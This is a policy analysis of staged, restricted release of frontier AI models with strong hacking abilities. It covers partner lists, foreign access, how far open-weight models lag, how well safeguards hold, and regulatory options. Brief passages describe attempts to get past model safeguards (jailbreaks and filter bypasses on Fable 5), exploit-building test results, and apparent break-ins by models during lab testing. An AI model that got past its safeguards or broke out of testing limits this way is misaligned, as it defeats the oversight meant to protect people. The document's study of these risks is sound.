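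At least four of the 11 outside launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so before Glasswing began. Three of the four also sell Mythos Preview to other members through their cloud services. This overlap is poor evidence of favouritism, because it would be hard to design a serious programme without the companies that make Windows, Android and much of the world's cloud software, and the researchers' 2025 examples included all of these investors except NVIDIA. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest whenever it has to choose between an investor and an investor's competitor, which is one argument for letting an independent body choose.

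According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC noted that the developers' lists had often included major enterprise customers. Having the government choose removes the developers' commercial motive but can make a place on the list more valuable. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a technology policy newsletter from India, argues that official selection makes participation a competitive advantage. If membership helps companies win business, they will lobby to keep access restricted even after the danger has passed.

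### Foreign governments and banks

Banks were the first foreign organisations to complain loudly about being left out. Among US banks, JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup reportedly had access by late April. European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European institution with access, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, but British banks couldn't use it to check their own systems.

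Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called on the EU to demand access to Mythos. It argued that banks couldn't realistically test their defences against an attacker with the model unless they had it too, The Next Web reports. Euro-area finance ministers then pressed for access at a meeting in Brussels. Anthropic spent weeks discussing access with European banks before the US government intervened, according to Payment Expert (2026). Officials feared the technology could fall into the wrong hands or spread too widely overseas.

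European supervisors told banks to prepare anyway. Claudia Buch, the chief supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to bank chief executives asking them to prioritize protecting systems connected to the internet, according to Euronext. Her ECB colleague Frank Elderson said "lack of access is no excuse for inertia", Startmag reports. Banks can install patches faster and disconnect old systems without Mythos, but they can't find the flaws that only a model of that class would turn up in software they wrote themselves. No outside partner is likely to search that software for them.

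The June expansion seemed to settle some of these complaints, but ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Cisco and the American industrial security firm Dragos kept Mythos Preview while ENISA lost access. Access now depended more on nationality than on how many people an organisation protects.

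The 18-day controls ended on 30 June, but ENISA waited much longer for Mythos 5. On 10 September, an EU spokesman said that the agency had received the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had first released to outside users only a week earlier.

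Some verified US organisations also got a newer version, Mythos 5.1, before others. Anthropic offered it only to them until October, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. In November it made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector teams on a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate.

The US government has reasonable grounds for caution, because it can inspect an American company's premises and prosecute its staff but has much less power over a foreign bank that misuses a model or loses control of an account. Still, nationality is a crude measure of risk. A European bank may run the same software as American banks, and a flaw in Samsung phones endangers American owners as much as Korean ones.

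These disputes are some of the best evidence that staged access was becoming a market precedent. The Bundesbank and the finance ministers asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, rather than for its general release or withdrawal, and so accepted that a developer would give such a model to selected organisations first. ENISA's access to both companies' models by September suggests that large foreign institutions had come to expect the same treatment from each developer.

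### Wider access and the risk of leaks

The usual reply to excluded defenders is that every new partner is another place where the model could leak. If each partner independently has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an intruder use the model, the chance of at least one failure among *n* partners in a given year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Partners | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
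| 200 | 18% |
| 650 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the real figure would vary widely between partners. If a developer admits the most secure organisations first, partners admitted later may be riskier than average. Large partners may also be riskier than small ones, because more of their employees use the model.

The best-documented case gives little support to the idea that expanding access causes leaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* raised that concern about the June expansion, but the intruders had reportedly got in through a supplier on launch day, when there were only about 50 partners. One incident is not enough to estimate a rate, though, and a developer may never detect an intruder who uses a stolen account sparingly.

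The number of leaks also matters less than what each one exposes. Partners use the model through accounts and don't hold copies of it, so admitting more of them adds little to the risk that someone steals one. A defender who receives only patches through a scanning tool adds even less risk.

The benefit of adding a partner also changes. The first 50 organisations maintained software that much of the world uses, and the two-thousandth probably protects fewer people. A developer should stop admitting partners when the next one would add more expected harm from leaks than protection. In April, an intruder with Mythos Preview had abilities that no public model offered, but a leak does less harm once competitors sell similar abilities. A short list is therefore easiest to justify in the first weeks after a breakthrough. Volunteer maintainers of critical code are the main exception, because they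 are few, their fixes reach everyone who uses the code, and a developer can give them patches without giving them the model.

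## What open-weight and unrestricted models do to a restriction

However carefully a developer picks its partners, it controls only its own model. A head start ends when attackers get a comparable capability from any source, such as a rival's product or an open-weight model. The effective window is therefore the shorter of two periods:

*effective window = min(planned window, time until an unrestricted equal appears)*

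In the two-flaw version of the *Oracle's Gambit* game, a developer does best by holding its model back for 24 weeks. Suppose a developer plans to do this, but somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model after 10 weeks. Defenders then get a 10-week head start. If the developer keeps its restriction for the remaining 14 weeks, it loses 0.05 units a week, or 0.7 in total, without keeping any capability from attackers.

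A ten-week window would still help. On the game's averages, a defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch for a single flaw in week 10.2, just after the window closes. An attacker with an equal model could then use the patch to develop an exploit in about 3.4 weeks. By then, roughly three in five users would still be unprotected, compared with two in five if the window were 12 weeks.

The rule applies to each skill separately, because an open-weight model may match a restricted one at finding flaws long before it does at building exploits.

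### How far open-weight models trail

The lag in general ability is short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers train partly for the public tests.

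Hacking skill has to be measured separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the longer cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a figure of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months.

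| Estimate of the cyber lag | Months | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 | 26–43 |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 | 25 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 | 17–30 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 | 26–30 |

A developer planning a 24-week restriction could therefore expect most of that time to pass before open-weight models caught up, but couldn't count on all of it. AISI warned in July that its estimate might not hold for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had both made unusually large jumps in capability. Open-weight developers might have needed longer to match those two models.

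*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, days before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the model's parameters. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into exploits. Kimi K3 got part of the way on many of them but never produced a complete exploit that ran the attacker's own code. The leading American models, with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20 of the 41.

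Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, and finished it once in ten attempts. That put it behind Mythos Preview and roughly level with Opus 4.6, a closed model from five months earlier. The testing firm Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models but had no verified successes on the firm's hardest tests.

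### When Mythos got an open-weight equal

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave it first to selected security partners and delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen noticed that the announcement used language similar to Project Glasswing's. They quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

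This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's example reached developers outside the United States. But Z.ai limited its version of staged access to two weeks, a fifth of the time a defender in the game needs to patch one flaw. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model after that.

How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos depends on the skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the scores from Z.ai's own tests:

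| Model | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Building exploits (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them, which helps explain why assessments of it differed. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that Anthropic put the model in the same class as Mythos and criticised its weak safeguards. Epoch AI's combined measure placed it 6 to 7 months behind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment deserves some suspicion, but Z.ai's scores support it on finding flaws.

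Moonshot closed more of the gap in the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before it published the model's parameters. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found the two models level on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. No open-weight model had managed that before. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been more capable if Moonshot had kept the hacking data, but outsiders can't check that.

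Mythos Preview went to its first announced partners on 7 April. If Z.ai kept to its timetable, an open-weight model that could find flaws equally well was available about 20 weeks later. One that could carry out whole attacks equally well came in November, after 30 to 34 weeks. For a 24-week plan, the head start was slightly too short in finding flaws but long enough in carrying out whole attacks. AISI concluded that the lag of open-weight models had "broadly held", so Mythos Preview's larger advance didn't give defenders much more time than earlier, smaller ones had.

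### Whether small models could already do it

Some security researchers argued that the restriction gave hardly any head start. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, updated within two days of Glasswing's launch, tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort works at AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing flaws.

All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE gave them a lot of help. It showed them the faulty function on its own, so they didn't have to search the rest of the operating system, and explained where the function's input came from. For a follow-up question about exploiting the flaw, it also told them which of the system's defences were missing. The models reasoned well, but none came up with the method Mythos Preview had used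 to get round a limit on the size of the attack, and AISLE didn't test whether their alternatives worked.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models solved the whole problem, another solved most of it, and one classified the code as secure.

A reader then asked whether the models could tell when a flaw had been fixed. AISLE ran six of them three times on each of two versions of the FreeBSD code, one faulty and one corrected. They found the flaw in every run on the faulty version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version. A model that did this across a whole operating system would overwhelm its users with false alarms. Fort accepts this and concludes that the expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model.

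*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, objects that much of AISLE's result depended on its hints. A reply on the essay's page cites an experiment by the security firm Semgrep in which even leading models missed the flaws when not told where to look. Mythos Preview had to find the right few lines among millions, which was a large part of what it did.

AISLE's earlier record supports its case better than these tests do. Since mid-2025 it had found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects without Mythos Preview. Expert attackers could presumably have built a similar system, so the restriction denied them speed and skill at building exploits more than the ability to find zero-days at all.

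The help AISLE gave also resembles what an attacker can learn from a patch. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its source code but hadn't yet shipped them to users. So an open-weight model that is poor at finding flaws unaided can still be dangerous in the days after a fix is published.

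Claims that a model "matches Mythos" need scrutiny. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* on 1 July that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos in targeted tests of finding flaws. But later that month, GLM-5.2 built no complete exploits in the British and American tests.

### Stamos's case for Fable 5

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, it had to assume that attackers would gain something from Fable 5 that they couldn't get elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter disputing this. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the letter as calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

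In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos argued that the ban took a tool from defenders without taking anything from attackers. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find and demonstrate individual flaws, but not to search a huge program for hours and produce complete attacks, the ability he thought set Mythos apart. He said that Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and some Chinese models could do everything Amazon had shown.

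Stamos was probably right about what Amazon found, and Anthropic had made the same point. He was less careful when he said GPT-5.5 would write full exploits without refusing. In OpenAI's comparison, the default version declined to write one even for a publicly known flaw. Stamos also works for Corridor, an AI security company that benefits from access to good models.

His argument doesn't extend to releasing Mythos 5 without safeguards. He said Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and was especially good at writing working exploits, so an unrestricted release would have given attackers capabilities they didn't already have.

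Stamos also pointed out that after seeing Washington switch off an American model overnight, companies had a reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup. A clumsy restriction can therefore increase demand for models that nobody can restrict.

### A public equal with safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about 16 days after Glasswing's launch, and it matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks. If GPT-5.5's safeguards were worthless, its release cut the time the restriction on Mythos Preview was effective to little more than two weeks, but if they worked perfectly, it didn't shorten that time at all.

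Safeguards can fail in places and still protect most of the head start that staged access provides, though the evidence for this is indirect. With its normal safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to hardly any of the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although AISI made some progress towards one. Amazon got past one of Fable 5's filters but did not reach the full abilities of Mythos 5.

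In AISI's tests, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed almost no resistance, and the safeguards on Kimi K3, also open-weight, didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In August, according to Axios, researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Attackers might choose such tools because safeguards on public models hinder them or just because the tools are cheap, so this one case is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

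A better measure would be how often criminals get working exploits from GPT-5.5 or Fable 5. Developers are least likely to notice the successful attempts, so even their own counts would be too low.

Safeguards on a public model also don't have to be permanent. Once an open-weight model offers the same skill, attackers have little reason to try to bypass the filters. Anthropic has since relaxed its safeguards in Fable 5.1, which lets users look for flaws in source code but still blocks riskier requests. With GLM-5.3 freely available, refusing to find flaws would mostly inconvenience defenders.

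### Slowing the models that catch up

A government can also lengthen the effective window by delaying the arrival of an equally capable unrestricted model. Suppose that model would arrive after 20 weeks and a policy delays it by six. A 24-week restriction would then be effective for all 24 weeks instead of 20, so defenders would gain four weeks. They would gain the other two only if the developer extended its restriction to 26 weeks.

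American controls on exports of advanced chips are meant to slow Chinese developers in this way. Sivesind called GLM-5.2 exactly what the export-control regime was designed to prevent. GLM-5.3 exposed another weakness in relying on chip controls. Z.ai says the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Z.ai therefore more than doubled its score at building exploits without training a new base model. Later training also needs chips, so the controls may still have slowed Z.ai. The delay is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how fast Z.ai would have moved with all the chips it wanted.

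The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This is plausible, because a model that learns from the answers of public American models will see few working exploits, which those models usually refuse to write. If distillation is the reason, vetting and safeguards slow down rival developers as well as criminals.

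A developer can train a model to write exploits without copying a stronger model. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so the model can learn by trying and being rewarded for success. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise in controlled environments, and its hacking skill grew faster than the company expected. Limits on copying might explain why Kimi K3 was weak in July, but they didn't stop Moonshot from reaching the level of Mythos 5 by the autumn.

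### Whether restriction is futile

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) sets out the case against worrying about these risks. Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release.

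A wave of critical flaws followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive overhaul of how people work with software. The calm and the wave are both inconclusive evidence. Defenders find and disclose many critical flaws themselves, so a surge in disclosures may be a sign of progress.

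A bigger problem with using a September release to judge the April restriction is that Glasswing's partners had been patching for about 20 weeks by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If a release in September did little harm, that head start may be part of the reason. But Glasswing's slow progress with volunteer projects limits how much credit it deserves.

The futility argument is strongest against long restrictions on modest abilities. By autumn, withholding a model because it could find flaws in source code achieved little. The argument is much weaker against restrictions on building exploits and carrying out whole attacks, where the best closed models kept a lead of several months. AISI describes that lead as preparation time for defenders. A developer can't know in advance when an equally capable model will appear, so it makes sense to make the most important fixes first and to loosen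 each restriction as open-weight models catch up with the skill it covers.

Others conclude that developers shouldn't publish such models at all. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking ability would greatly increase the threat. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells closed models, but its motives don't change the fact that nobody can recall published weights if the release turns out to be a mistake.

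Open-weight models also help people whom restricted programmes leave out, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after its breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. In the game, giving Mythos Preview to both sides widened the attacker's lead, which supports the critic.

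Even so, an American rule against open release would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models ended the head start. Beijing has far more power over them. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were already warning in July that Beijing might tighten its policy. But doing so would mean restricting the kind of model that has driven China's rise in AI.

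## Policy options for releasing dual-use models

No developer acting alone can promise defenders a head start of a fixed length, because a rival's release can end it at any time. Companies and governments have at least six ways to organise the release of a dual-use model, and could combine several.

| Option | Example | Who decides | Trigger | How a restriction ends | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
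| Company policies alone | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Each developer | The developer's own danger threshold | When the developer chooses | A rival can ignore it |
| Shared industry standard | "Common limits" proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist | Participating developers | A measure they all use | When a developer reaches the agreed milestone | Rivals may break competition law by agreeing to wait |
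| Time-limited government testing | The June executive order, if officials published the criteria | A testing agency | A common test | On a fixed date | A few weeks is too short for much patching |
| Licensing by statute | The temporary restrictions that the Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow | A regulator, subject to the courts | Whatever the law specifies | With approval or on expiry | Slow to set up, and open to political abuse |
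| Independent vetting body | The independent body Anthropic suggested in April | The body's staff, for access only | None of its own | The developer still decides | One wrong refusal shuts a defender out everywhere |
| Liability or safe harbour | The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed | Courts | A careless release that causes harm | When waiting longer is no longer reasonable care | Courts act after the damage |

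### Choosing which models to restrict

Lawmakers have mostly identified dangerous models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer knows the figure in advance, and an inspector can check it against records. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires safety disclosures from AI developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

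A regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may be too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

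Lowering the compute threshold only delays the point at which equally capable models fall below it. Suppose developers learn each year to train an equally good model with a third of the compute. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so it would fall below the new threshold in just over two years.

Compute still has some use, though. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. But a reply noted that the word "most" doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶. The threshold might catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later ones trained with less compute.

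Kaplan's article was mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower is better. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using it to set limits on development. The difficulty is that loss doesn't register what a model learns in the later stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

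| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best loss by a wide margin but scored 12 points below o3 on general ability. Kaplan also warned that developers can change a model's loss by training or evaluating it differently, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Pretraining loss is close to useless for measuring hacking ability, since GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and so would have the same loss despite their very different scores at building exploits.

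Companies mostly use capability thresholds. They name dangerous abilities in advance, test for them and tie release decisions to the results. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this process. OpenAI's Critical level is one example of a threshold. This approach measures the right thing, but the company that wants to sell the model also writes the threshold, runs the test and can revise both. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different ratings in good faith.

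A common test run by an outside agency would avoid that. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that developers justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some limit, and warns that few tests are still hard enough to show this. The proof needed to trigger restrictions is easier to get, because one successful attack on a hardened network shows that a model can attack such networks. A failure proves much less, because the testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools. The rule would therefore have to specify the budget, the tools and the state of the safeguards. The agency would also have to keep building harder tests, since models have already beaten Zero Energy.

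Somebody also has to decide which developers must take the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. This works well as a first filter, since regulators can identify a large company much more easily than a dangerous model. The test would then determine which of the company's models to restrict, and a compute threshold could cover small companies that use unusually large amounts of compute.

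### Deadlines, appeals and wider access

The June executive order sets no date for public release, so the effect of official inaction matters a great deal. If officials do nothing, the model stays off the market under a licensing rule but can be released under a rule with an expiry date once that date passes.

The waiting period in US merger law is a working example of a restriction that expires. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They can then complete the deal unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. A rule for AI models could similarly set a 12-week restriction and require officials to give written reasons for extending it. The 12 weeks should start only when the developer hands over a finished model with its test results. Otherwise, companies could use up the period by sending incomplete files.

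Access could also widen by default during that time. For instance, makers of operating systems and maintainers of critical open-source code might get the model in the first week, all other vetted defenders in the fifth, and the public, with safeguards, in the thirteenth. Anyone who wanted to block a step would have to justify doing so. If an unrestricted model matched one of the restricted skills early, the developer could drop the safeguards on that skill without waiting for the other skills to be matched.

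Appeals have to be decided before the restriction they challenge ends. For a restriction as short as June's 18-day export controls, that would mean a decision within days, and the judge or panel would need clearance to see classified tests. Defenders who are refused access also need a way to appeal, preferably to someone outside the company that refused them.

An expiry date can't work the same way for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. If officials discover in week 13 that they missed something, a developer can still switch off a hosted model or tighten its filters. It would make sense to require stronger evidence before publishing weights than before a hosted release.

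### Company policies as a market for caution

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that company policies can spread without any law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

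This account of a market precedent comes from Amodei, an interested party who has tried to create such precedents. It fits some practices better than others. A rival can copy an audit or a published risk report at modest cost. Holding back a flagship model costs more, and the first company to release one gets the sales. Amodei accepts that competition can also drive a race to the bottom.

Companies that release open-weight models have so far chosen brief or partial restraint, as with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no outsider could require them to do more.

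### When rivals agree to wait

A shared standard would give developers some assurance that their competitors are also holding back. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the same "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These limits concern how fast companies develop models, but the same design could govern release. Each developer could promise that any model that passes a common hacking test will be available only through vetted programmes for 12 weeks.

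Part of a standard already exists. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Washington is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The reported commitments cover how each company supervises its own work, a much less sensitive subject for competitors to agree on than when to sell a product.

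Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Four consumers used it on 18 September to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint contains no leaked emails and relies almost entirely on public statements:

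1. Amodei proposed that companies coordinate their pace, and wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law.
2. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption.
3. A day after that, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and they want triple damages. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The harm they allege, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), would fall on paying subscribers. An agreement to delay a finished model would fit that theory even better than an agreement to slow research, because subscribers could point to a product they couldn't buy.

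A safety motive may not do much to justify restricting competition. A society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a defence for suppressing competition. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case to argue against letting officials weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

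The Chamber, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Most opposed one but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. One contributor asked for "prompt (!)" replies. A letter that took six months would arrive too late for a 12-week restriction, so companies would need to get a standing procedure approved before anyone had a dangerous model.

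Officials have shown little sympathy for a broad antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an antitrust shield together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

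Miller is probably right about tests, severity scales and vetting criteria, which developers could share while each decides for itself when to sell. Pachocki's plan is shrewd in this respect because companies would adopt the limits individually. A common release date is the most dangerous thing for developers to agree on, but it is also what defenders most need. That is a strong argument for having a law set the date, since developers would then be obeying a rule instead of making a bargain with one another.

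A standard would bind open-weight developers only if they joined. They would have an unusual reason to refuse, because they can't promise to monitor users or withdraw access once they have released a model's weights.

### Government testing and licensing

Time-limited testing is the smaller change from current US practice. The government would publish which models it tests, which results lead to a restriction and when the restriction expires, but keep the test tasks secret. In June the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Published criteria would solve that problem and give developers a standard to cite in an appeal.

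The weakness of voluntary testing is that patching takes longer than testing. An agency might need four weeks to establish that a model is dangerous, and by then defenders will have barely started patching. Testing therefore has to lead to a further period of restricted access, which a voluntary scheme can't compel a developer to accept.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law that lets the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The center would apply those protections to open-weight models too. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of what it proposes.

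A full licensing system would go further and require approval for every covered release. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts might treat such a system. They compare it to aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear reactor permits, and consider requiring approval for training a model, publishing its parameters or offering access online. They conclude that an agency would need new legislation, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of such importance. They think the constitutional protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its parameters, so a licensing requirement for publishing parameters might survive a challenge.

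Their main practical worry is that rulemaking is too slow for models that arrive every few months. An agency normally has to propose a rule, collect comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the expiry date and the appeal into the law and letting the agency update only the test. That would also limit the harm a hostile administration could do, although officials who control the test could still abuse it.

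Amodei's outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of these headings concerns who should get a finished model first. A law along those lines could pass without changing who chooses the trusted partners.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which took effect a year earlier. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. A member of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act adds that the office can obtain access to a model, run its own evaluations and require safeguards. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide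 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers are more for correcting a release than for staging one. The Act doesn't require approval before launch or create a list of defenders who get a model early. It does cover open-weight models, though their developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the break-ins during testing in 2026. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents.

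Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions. The Commission answers that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models a company keeps to itself, and notes that an internal research model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

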